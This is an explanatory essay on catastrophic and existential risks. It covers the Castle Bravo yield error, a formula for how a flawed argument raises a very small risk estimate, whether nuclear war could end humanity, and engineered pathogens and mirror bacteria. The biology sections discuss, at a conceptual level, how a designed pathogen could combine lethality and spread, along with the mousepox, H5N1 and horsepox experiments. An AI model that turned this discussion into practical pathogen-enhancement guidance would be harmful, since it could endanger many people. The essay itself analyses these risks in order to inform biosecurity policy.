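In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (about 18,000 square kilometres) and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

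The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. They are said to have expected only one of the fuel's two forms of lithium, lithium-6, to add much energy. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) accept this account and say that the neglected form, lithium-7, supplied most of the explosion's energy. If so, the prediction would have been wrong even if every calculation about lithium-6 was correct. However, in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) call the lithium-7 explanation false. Nobody disputes that the prediction failed, but Bravo is a less certain example of an overlooked reaction than most people who cite it suppose.

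Bravo yielded about 2.5 times what its designers expected. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have cut the safety factor from 1.6 to 0.64, and the calculation would have predicted a spreading fire. But the bomb would still have been a million times too small to start it. Bravo's designers also wanted the most accurate prediction possible, so they were as likely to guess too low as too high, while Konopinski and his co-authors had deliberately exaggerated the danger.

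### When the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to explain why a very low estimate of risk deserves suspicion. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientist's calculation of the probability of catastrophe assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the original estimate. The same two assumptions would hardly change an estimate much larger than one in a million.

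| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1% higher |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubled |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Ord and colleagues class Bravo as a failure of the model, since physicists understood the general theory but applied it too narrowly. A calculation failure lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

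Flaws in papers are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That probably underestimates the rate of serious errors, because the flaws in many papers are never noticed.

Almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher, so extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the risk than lower it. A serious objection to the formula is that it could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that refusing to drop it is just as likely to be disastrous. Their reply depends on a judgement about which dangers are plausible. Ignition of the atmosphere was plausible enough in 1942 to need a calculation,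 so the pencil is a poor comparison for it.

Using independent arguments reduces the risk that a hidden flaw leads to a wrong conclusion. If the energy-loss argument and the argument from the stars each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million. But both rely on the same theory of how nuclei overcome their electrical repulsion, so an error in it could undermine both. Bethe treated the stars as supplementary evidence because physicists had calculated stellar temperatures, not measured them.

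### Could billions die?

Bethe thought nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger than a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. People often confuse three claims about a large nuclear war: that billions could die, that civilisation might never recover, and that humans could go extinct. Extinction would also mean billions of deaths and no recovery, so it cannot be more likely than either of those outcomes.

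There is good evidence that billions could die. Xia and colleagues estimate that up to 5.3 billion people could be left without food, but only if the war produces 150 million tonnes of soot and countries stop trading. A war could also cause famine by cutting the supply of fertiliser. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser helps to grow the food of about half of humanity, and China, India, Russia and the United States are among the largest producers. If a war destroyed their factories, ports and power grids, farmers in many other countries would have smaller harvests even if there were little soot.

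No one has modelled the combined loss of fertiliser, fuel, trade and sunlight, so there is no reliable estimate of the death toll. A war between two smaller nuclear powers might leave most of the world's industry working, but the claim is about what a large war could do, and it doesn't depend on the most extreme soot estimates.

### Would anyone survive?

The explosions could not reach everyone. Suppose a war used all 12,500 of the world's nuclear weapons, and each had a yield of 1 megaton, far more than most have. Each explosion would cause heavy blast damage within 2.8 kilometres. Together, the damaged areas would cover about 308,000 square kilometres, or 0.2 per cent of the Earth's land. That area could include the centres of most large cities, but more than a billion people live in the countryside.

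Fallout would reach farther, but most of its radiation fades quickly. The dose rate falls to about a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it is about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. People far from the targets would receive much smaller doses, which would increase cancer but would not kill most of them. In the 1950s, many people feared that fallout would kill everyone.

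Hunger is the more serious threat to people far away, but geography would reduce it in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. All nine nuclear-armed states are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Southern Hemisphere has more ocean, which cools slowly and keeps nearby land warmer. In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia could still feed its people, largely because wheat tolerates cool weather and provides about half of Australians' calories once trade stops. New Zealand also did better than most countries. Refugees might arrive in both countries, whose harvests would then have to feed more people.

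Stored food would give survivors time to adapt. The world usually has more than 800 million tonnes of grain in storage, though much of it is in countries that a large war would hit. A tonne can feed four or five people for a year, so the total could feed eight billion people for five to six months, or a much smaller number of survivors until the grain spoiled. Some food sources need little sunlight. Seaweed grows quickly in cool, dim water, mushrooms grow on dead wood, and companies already make animal feed from bacteria grown on natural gas. Few of these could replace farming for billions of people, particularly if factories had no power, but they might keep a few million alive.

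The species could continue from far fewer than that. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology is that 50 breeding adults can avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 can preserve enough genetic variety for the long term. The true numbers may be several times higher, but even 8,000 people would be only one in a million of those alive today. In 1790 fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and their Polynesian companions, settled on remote Pitcairn Island. Violence killed most of the men within ten years, but by 1856 nearly 200 people lived there.

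These arguments are weaker than they look because each covers only one problem, and a country that could survive any one of these problems might not survive all of them at once. New Zealand might grow enough food in a cold decade, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all its petrol and diesel. Its farmers would have to cope with poor weather without enough fuel, fertiliser or spare parts. Stronger ultraviolet light could damage the remaining crops, and disease would spread more easily among hungry people whose hospitals had run out of medicine.

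Whether everyone died would depend on how closely the fates of different communities were linked. If 1,000 isolated communities each had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving the aftermath, and their chances were independent, the probability that all of them died out would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If one cause, such as a longer and deeper winter than any model predicts, decided the fate of them all, that probability would be 99 per cent. The case for survival depends on the assumption that some places would escape the worst conditions. That is reasonable for an Earth with such varied climates, but it is the kind of assumption that Ord and colleagues warn about.

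A larger arsenal could make extinction more likely. The world had more than five times as many nuclear weapons in 1985 as in 2023, and countries could build that many again. Soot would not increase in proportion, because a city can burn only once. But a country with more weapons could attack places that a war today would probably spare, including the southern countries on which the argument that humanity would survive depends. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that governments could also design hydrogen bombs to spread long-lasting radioactivity and kill everyone. As far as is publicly known, no country has built one.

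The evidence that today's nuclear arsenals could kill everyone is weak. Nobody has shown, step by step, how a war would kill the last people in the countries best placed to survive. The argument that some people would survive is much stronger, but it relies on models of conditions after a large nuclear war, which no one has observed.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

If a billion people survived a nuclear war, the world would still have more people than it did in 1750, just before the Industrial Revolution, when the population was about 800 million. The survivors would also have books, domesticated crops and vast amounts of refined metal in the ruins. Past disasters give some reason to hope that civilisation would recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century without ending its states, cities or trade. The city of Rome had perhaps a million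 inhabitants in ancient times and did not reach that number again until the twentieth century, but by then European civilisation had grown far beyond its ancient level.

None of these disasters affected every region at once, and none left survivors who depended on modern industry. Most people in rich countries cannot farm without machines and have few working animals to replace those machines. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do so again. Whether they could rebuild industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution started only once, in Britain, with plenty of coal close to the surface. People have since used up much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. But large open-cast coal mines remain, and survivors could also rebuild more slowly using wood, wind and water power.

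Recovery would not need to be fast. If the survivors had only a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding in each thousand years, their chance of still having failed after 500,000 years would be 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. The collapse would be permanent only if something blocked every attempt to rebuild or wiped out the survivors first. A lasting shortage of some essential resource could block rebuilding, and a small population would be more vulnerable to later disease, famine or eruptions.

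There are plausible ways civilisation might never recover from a nuclear war, but nobody has strong evidence that this is likely. There is better support for a collapse lasting centuries, because repairing power grids and factories takes materials and specialists from many countries.

### War as a cause of other dangers

Even if people survived the explosions and the cold, a nuclear war could still lead to an existential catastrophe. Surviving governments that feared another attack might rush to develop engineered pathogens or powerful AI systems, with fewer precautions and less cooperation. One government might conquer the rest and set up a permanent dictatorship. Dangerous organisms might escape from laboratories that had lost their electricity and staff.

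The Second World War is the best evidence for this route. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States had a working weapon less than seven years later, partly because of fear that Germany would build one first. Because the project was secret, a few physicists decided among themselves whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The physicists took the question seriously and got the answer right, but they could not ask outside experts to look for mistakes, a check that Ord and colleagues recommend for arguments with such high stakes.

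Disasters can also make governments more careful. The Second World War led to the atomic bomb, but also to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, public anger after the Castle Bravo test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. A nuclear war might persuade the survivors to give up their remaining weapons, or to build more of them. There are too few comparable cases to say which is more likely, so this route to existential catastrophe is plausible, but its probability is unknown.

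## Why might an engineered pathogen be worse than a natural one?

Evolution favours pathogens that spread well, and killing people often gets in the way of spreading. Someone designing a pathogen could aim for harm instead, and might produce a disease deadlier than any in history. It is much less clear whether such a disease is biologically possible, or whether even that could kill everyone.

### The worst natural pandemics

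The Black Death killed about 50 million people in Europe between 1346 and 1353, or 50 to 60 per cent of the population, according to Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). This estimate comes from tax registers, parish records and similar documents from a few parts of Europe, and some historians put the share nearer 40 per cent. The plague also killed many people in western Asia and North Africa, but nobody has a reliable global count. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, compares estimates of the share of humanity killed by each of the three worst pandemics.

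| Pandemic | Best estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, 541–542 | 0.6–4.4% | 24% |
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 10% | 44% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 0.9% | 10% |

The right-hand column divides the largest death toll listed on Wikipedia by the population at the time, so its figures are extremes that few historians would defend. By the best estimates, only the Black Death killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a global catastrophe, and it barely reached that. COVID-19 had killed about 27 million people, or 0.3 per cent of humanity, by November 2023.

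*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as many as half their people. Losses were heavier in the Americas, where the native population fell from about 54 million in 1492 to 5.6 million by 1600, though war, conquest and slavery caused part of this decline. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an estimate that the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America lost 98 per cent of their people. Several diseases had reached populations with no immunity to any of them.

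The Abenaki still exist, so a people can survive even a loss of that size. But many American societies lost their land and independence to colonists who were largely immune to the same diseases, so their history is a poor guide to whether a society can recover by itself. After a global pandemic, there might be no healthy outsiders to conquer the survivors or to help them.

### Why the deadliest diseases seldom spread best

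Experiments never confirmed that all pathogens gradually become harmless, as *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts. Biologists believed this for much of the twentieth century, reasoning that a pathogen gains nothing by killing its host, and usually credited the idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith. A different theory has largely replaced it.

Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, explain both theories with the same formula. It gives a pathogen's basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one infected person infects on average when nobody is immune:

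R0 = β / (γ + δ)

Here β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, γ is the daily rate at which patients recover, and δ is the daily rate at which the disease kills them. Biologists use δ to measure virulence, the harm a pathogen does to its host. An infection lasts 1/(γ + δ) days on average, so a higher death rate leaves less time to infect others. If the three quantities were independent, evolution would push δ towards zero, as Smith expected.

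The biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May objected that the quantities are linked. A pathogen that multiplies faster in the body passes more easily to other people, but it also does more damage. According to this trade-off theory of virulence, the most successful pathogen will be moderately virulent if each further increase in damage brings a smaller increase in spread than the last. The invented figures below illustrate this for a disease that would last ten days if it killed nobody.

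| Patients who die | Average days infectious | New infections per day | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 9% | 9.1 | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The strain that kills 9 per cent of patients would spread fastest and displace the others. The one that kills 90 per cent would die out, because each patient would infect fewer than one other person.

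The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Australia, which released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its wild rabbits. At first the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected. The strains that evolved later were milder on average, although very lethal ones still circulate. Smallpox, by contrast, became deadlier over the centuries. HIV's virulence fell in Uganda, did not change in Switzerland, and rose in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States.

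Few studies have directly tested the trade-off. Kun and colleagues cite a review that found only nine studies of how transmission varies with virulence, and the combined result of those studies was not statistically significant. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) also reports few demonstrations of the trade-off, perhaps because the experiments are difficult. Most of the studies did not measure the death, transmission and recovery rates in the formula.

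The theory also has exceptions. It depends on death cutting the infectious period short, but some diseases kill people after they have stopped infecting others. If the deaths in the last row of the table came only after the ten infectious days, R0 would be 4 instead of 0.4, and natural selection would not favor milder strains. People can catch Ebola from corpses, so a patient's death does not end transmission. A pathogen that has just jumped from another species has had no time to adapt to people, so it may be far deadlier than the theory predicts.

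### What a designer could ignore

An engineered pathogen would resemble one that has just jumped between species, because evolution in people would not yet have shaped its virulence. Its designer could also choose traits that evolution would not favour. Natural selection might replace it with milder strains, but perhaps only after it had infected billions of people.

Biology may nevertheless make some traits hard to combine. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* describes the trade-off in most models as a genetic constraint, where changing one trait forces a change in another. A designer can ignore what evolution favours but would still face any such constraint. How much worse an engineered pathogen could be therefore depends largely on why deadly diseases seldom spread well, and the evidence for the trade-off theory is too limited to settle this.

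Millett and Snyder-Beattie observe that each of the worst properties a disease could have already exists in nature. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it. The 1918 influenza reached almost every human community, and chickenpox can infect more than 95 per cent of a population. But no known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, transmissibility, global reach and resistance to medicine. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think natural evolution is unlikely to produce such a disease, but that advances in biotechnology might allow it.

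Finding each property in a different disease does not prove that one pathogen could combine them. Cheetahs can run at 100 kilometres per hour and elephants can weigh five tonnes, but no animal does both, and breeders could not produce one that did. Diseases that already combine at least two of the properties are better evidence. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of patients, and each patient infected an estimated 3.5 to 6 other people. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease is highly contagious and kills 80 to 100 per cent of adult rabbits. High lethality and rapid spread can evidently occur together in a mammal, although it may help the rabbit virus spread that rabbits live close together and young ones can carry it without falling ill.

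The most detailed official assessment, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), was more sceptical about entirely new organisms. The study, done for the US Department of Defense, ranked possible misuses of biotechnology by how much concern they deserved. It put re-creating known viruses in the highest group. Making existing viruses more dangerous ranked slightly lower, because biological constraints and the skill required would limit it. Creating wholly new pathogens ranked lower still. The committee called its ranking a snapshot in time, and biology has advanced for eight years since.

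### Mousepox, influenza and horsepox

Three controversial experiments give some idea of what researchers can do to a virus. In 2001 an Australian team trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice reported that it had accidentally made an unusually lethal mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice with natural resistance to mousepox and even some vaccinated ones. Two of the researchers, Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, later gave an interview, *The mousepox experience* (2009), about dual-use research, meaning well-intentioned work that others could misuse.

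Researchers can therefore make a virus more dangerous without intending to, and a vaccine against the ordinary form may not work against the altered one. *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), an article in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, argued that immunologists already knew enough to expect the result. If so, the danger was foreseeable even though the team made the virus by accident.

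The experiment is only weak evidence about people, because mousepox does not infect humans and the same change to a human virus might have a different effect. The deaths also showed how lethal the virus was to infected mice, but not how easily it would spread. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) note in *Antipodal biosecurity?* that people often describe the experiment as a dangerous turn in biology, but they think the 2001 terrorist attacks did far more to make the American government pay attention to such research.

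The second controversy was about how easily a virus can spread. H5N1 influenza is a bird disease that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets in place of people to study influenza. NIH (2011), the American medical research agency that funded the work, said the results showed that H5N1 had more potential to become transmissible among mammals, perhaps including humans, than scientists had believed.

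That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that journals publish only the general findings. CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012) reported that Kawaoka disclosed in January 2012 that his virus had not killed the ferrets. Many people had assumed that the altered viruses were as deadly as ordinary H5N1. In February, according to CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier said that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it from one another, although high doses given directly could kill them.

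NSABB (2012) then reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for communicating the data and methods in Fouchier's once that paper had been further reviewed and revised. The government agreed in April, as The Scientist reported. The experiments showed that researchers could make a virus spread more easily between mammals, but they did not produce one that was both highly contagious and highly lethal, even in ferrets. This fits the idea of a biological constraint on combining the two, but two experiments are too few to establish one, and neither team was trying to make its virus as deadly as possible. Nobody knows how well either virus would have spread among people.

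Berger (2024), a policy case study, recounts that Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee in 2016 that they had synthesised horsepox, a virus that no longer existed in nature. They did the work partly to show that it was possible, and the news became public in 2017. According to Nautilus, horsepox does not affect humans, but critics worried that someone might follow the precedent to re-create its relative smallpox. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

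Scientists had already reconstructed the viruses that cause polio and the 1918 influenza, so the horsepox synthesis extended an existing capability to another family of viruses. It did not show that people without the team's expertise could do the same, or that anyone could make a virus worse than those in nature. But the harm a reconstructed virus would do to people is easier to predict than in the other two experiments, because doctors have centuries of experience with smallpox. That experience also suggests an upper limit on the danger. Smallpox killed about 500 million people in its last century without threatening human survival, although many adults then were immune because they had survived it as children.

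### Wildfire and stealth

A pandemic might destroy a civilisation without killing most of its people. Gopal and colleagues, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe two ways this could happen.

A "wildfire" pandemic is fast, obvious and very lethal. Most people could protect themselves by staying at home, but only while others kept supplying food, water and electricity and maintaining order. If too many of these workers died or refused to work, hungry households would have to go out for supplies and would spread the disease. More workers would then stay away, and services would deteriorate further. Fear alone could start this process, because workers who think their jobs might kill their families may stay at home even when infections are falling.

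A "stealth" pandemic spreads with few symptoms and causes severe illness years later. HIV has such a delay but spreads slowly, while COVID-19 spread quickly but harmed people within weeks. A disease with HIV's delay and COVID-19's speed could infect most of humanity before anyone knew it was dangerous. Even if scientists found it early, governments would have to impose unpopular measures while few people were seriously ill, and many people might not believe the warnings.

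The two kinds of pandemic need different defences. For a wildfire pandemic, Gopal and colleagues propose giving essential workers protective equipment good enough to let them keep working. A stealth pandemic would require monitoring that can find an unfamiliar pathogen before people fall ill, cleaner indoor air, and treatments for people already infected.

Vaccines would probably come too late for a wildfire pandemic. A billion people had received COVID-19 vaccines 586 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days in the next pandemic, but the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans in 100 days. Ordinary masks would help, but perhaps not enough. An N95 mask should in theory stop 95 per cent of particles, but in tests with coronavirus particles it stopped 79 to 90 per cent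 when worn correctly and 57 to 86 per cent when worn loosely. Better equipment already exists, and Gopal and colleagues argue that a country that prepared could become highly resistant to both kinds of pandemic.

They state that losing too many essential workers will make a society collapse, but they do not establish how many is too many. COVID-19 is little help because it killed fewer than 1 per cent of the people it infected, and most essential workers kept working. The Black Death is not a much better guide, because most of its survivors could grow their own food. People in a modern city depend on many more strangers, so the city may fail after smaller losses. But it also has soldiers, stockpiles and radio, and a government can decide which services to save in an emergency.

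Fear would also slow the disease. If a virus killed half its victims within days, people would avoid one another far more strictly than they did in 2020. The wildfire scenario is therefore most convincing for a pathogen so contagious that essential workers would catch it despite every precaution available today. In the stealth scenario, fear would come too late to slow the spread, but no known pathogen behaves in quite that way.

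### Why some people would survive

Extinction would require a pathogen to reach everyone and kill everyone it reached, or to leave so few people that they died out later. An epidemic usually ends before it has infected everybody, because infected people meet fewer and fewer others who can still catch the disease. In a simple model in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share of people infected, z, satisfies

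z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

With an R0 of 3, the epidemic infects 94 per cent of people. If it killed everyone it infected, about 480 million of today's eight billion people would survive because they never caught it. With an R0 of 6, the highest of the smallpox estimates above, about 20 million would survive.

Real populations mix less evenly than this, so more people would probably escape. When influenza reached the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Remote islands, polar stations and isolated forest peoples would have some chance of avoiding even a very contagious disease. But a quarantine works only if people know they need one. A stealth pathogen might reach nearly every island that receives visitors, so only the most isolated groups could rely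 on distance.

Some infected people would probably survive as well, because immune systems differ. About 1 per cent of people of northern European descent inherit strong resistance to most strains of HIV. The closest thing to a real test of the danger took place in Australia, where people deliberately released the myxoma virus among rabbits. It killed nearly every rabbit it infected, hundreds of millions in all, but a few were resistant, and their descendants repopulated the country. However, insects spread myxoma, and nobody designed it to overcome resistance.

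Even if only one person in 10,000 survived, 800,000 people would remain in the world. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, who would need to find one another and then feed themselves.

A designer might try to defeat each of these protections, but could not know whether the attempt had worked. Animals are an imperfect guide to how a virus behaves in people, as the ferret experiments illustrate, and laboratory tests cannot include every isolated community or every inherited difference in immunity. This uncertainty makes it hard to design a pathogen that would reliably cause extinction, but someone could still cause a catastrophe by mistake.

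Disease has occasionally driven species to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that most of the known cases are amphibians and that only one is a mammal, a rat that lived on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. A species confined to one island cannot escape, while people live on every continent. The amphibian cases are more worrying because the fungus responsible for many of them infects hundreds of species, so it can persist in hardier animals while it kills off more vulnerable ones. In the model above, a disease disappears once it runs out of people to infect. A pathogen that also lived in animals, water or soil could keep infecting the survivors, which is one reason some biologists fear mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

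A pandemic that killed billions is easier to imagine than one that caused extinction. Gopal and colleagues argue that a severe enough pandemic would threaten every unprepared country, whereas even a nuclear war at the height of the Cold War would have spared most southern nations. But unlike a nuclear war, a pandemic would not darken the sky or burn cities, so survivors would have a normal harvest season and far more houses, tools and stored food per person than before. They would lack people who knew how to run power stations and fertiliser factories. Gopal and colleagues estimate that three billion people would starve without industrial fertiliser. That would be the worst disaster in history, but most of today's population would survive it.

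## What is the known-unknowns argument about synthetic biology?

The known-unknowns argument is that we shouldn't assume the risk from synthetic biology is negligible, because nobody knows how harmful the worst organism people could build would be. People sometimes use the argument to support much stronger claims than this. The main test case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

### The argument

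Several authors make parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People could build far more kinds of organism than have ever evolved. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, calls known biology a tiny fraction of possible biology.
2. Evolution did not search for harm. Lewis points out that it favours organisms that reproduce well, which is different from doing the most damage to another species.
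3. Design can reach what chance and evolution have not. In the journal *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, give the example of organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which could not evolve from existing life.
4. Nobody can yet put a limit on the worst result. One speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat from mirror organisms is lacking.
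5. So nobody should assume that the risk is negligible. Lewis thinks it would be optimistic to expect only familiar dangers among so many unexplored possibilities.

A rough calculation supports the claim that most possible biology is unexplored. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things mainly use 20 kinds. A short protein of 100 amino acids could therefore have 20^100 different sequences, or about 10^130. Suppose that 10^30 microbes, roughly the number alive today, had each tried a new sequence every second for four billion years. They would have tried about 10^47 sequences, a negligible fraction of the total.

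We can't infer from the number of untried proteins how many would be dangerous. Most would do nothing, and many of the rest would do what existing proteins already do. Lewis has better evidence that some would do something new, because engineers have already made enzymes that catalyze reactions that no natural enzyme is known to catalyze. But these enzymes don't show that design can produce a disease worse than natural ones. Lewis himself calls the evidence for catastrophic biological risks equivocal.

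Authors use the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" loosely. Lewis describes the whole unexplored space as "unknown unknowns", but how harmful a mirror bacterium would be is a known unknown, because biologists have already asked that question. Researchers can study a known unknown, but the only protection against an unknown unknown is a general precaution, such as monitoring for any unfamiliar disease.

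### If it were possible, would it have happened?

A natural reply is that four billion years of evolution would already have produced any organism capable of destroying most life. We are still here, so there is probably no such organism.

People have made the same argument about ice-nine, a fictional crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963). Ice-nine is a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so one crystal could freeze the oceans. The argument is that if water could easily form such a crystal, it would have done so by chance long ago. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, accepts that this is reasonable in some respects. But there are so many ways to arrange water molecules that random motion has tried only a minute fraction of them, even over billions of years. Somebody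 who understood water deeply could go straight to the promising arrangements.

A combination lock shows how large the difference can be. A lock with 12 wheels of ten digits has 10^12 combinations, so trying one per second would take up to 32,000 years. A thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most ten tries per wheel, or 120 in total, and can open the lock within two minutes. In the real world, uranium was on Earth for more than four billion years without anything like an atomic bomb, but physicists built one within seven years of discovering fission.

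Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how a danger might remain hidden. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would have little reason to think one possible. But if they learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the sand alight, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen considers it an open question whether people could discover anything comparable on Earth, and he does not claim that ice-nine is likely to be possible.

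His reply works better for some organisms than others, because mutations happen by chance but natural selection keeps the ones that help an organism reproduce. If one or two small changes might make a microbe spread much better, those changes have probably arisen many times, and their absence from nature is some evidence that they do not work. This reasoning fails for changes that would help only if thousands of them happened together, and for changes that would make the microbe more harmful without helping it reproduce. Mirror bacteria are an extreme case of the first kind, since evolution would have to reverse nearly every large molecule in a cell at once.

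### Mirror-image life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality. The two forms have the same parts but are not interchangeable, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. With a few exceptions, living things use only one form of each molecule, building DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones.

Handedness matters because molecules in the body work by fitting together. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it as food, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Chemists already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA because the body has trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them could last longer. These molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not treat them as a focus of concern.

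A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules. On its own, it would grow much like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on, if it had food it could use. Adamala and colleagues were worried about what would happen when it encountered other organisms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the process by which immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, and they did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.

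Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, but a healthy immune system clears them. If the immune system responded only weakly to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person. They would not need special adaptations to humans, so they might also infect many kinds of animals and plants. Outside the body, they would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

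Some steps in this account are better supported than others. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author of the paper, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was completely sure mirror bacteria would resist normal bacterial viruses. There is good reason to believe this, because these viruses reproduce using the bacterium's own machinery, and mirror machinery could not read their genes. He also predicted that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system completely or almost completely. The paper is more cautious about this, and the experiments behind it tested separate molecules. A whole bacterium would expose the immune system to thousands of kinds of molecule, and nobody knows whether the immune system would react strongly enough to some of them.

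### Scientists who changed their minds

Some of the people who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious research for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their leading ideas, according to Stephen Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

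A 1992 letter to *Science*, which Smith (2025) quoted in *Opening remarks* to the National Academies workshop, had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and urged anyone planning to make it to consider the matter in detail first. The question had therefore been a known unknown for at least 27 years before the Virginia meeting, but nobody had studied it thoroughly. Ornes writes that someone at Open Philanthropy suggested looking into it, and the organisation began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, who started reading about mirror life.

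Adamala and 37 colleagues published their warning in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not want new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

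Scientists seldom gain anything by declaring their own research goal too dangerous, so this change of mind is better evidence than a warning from people with nothing to give up. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of what biologists in general think, because anyone who remained unconvinced would not have signed, and all 38 authors relied on the same analysis.

### Objections, reviews and policies

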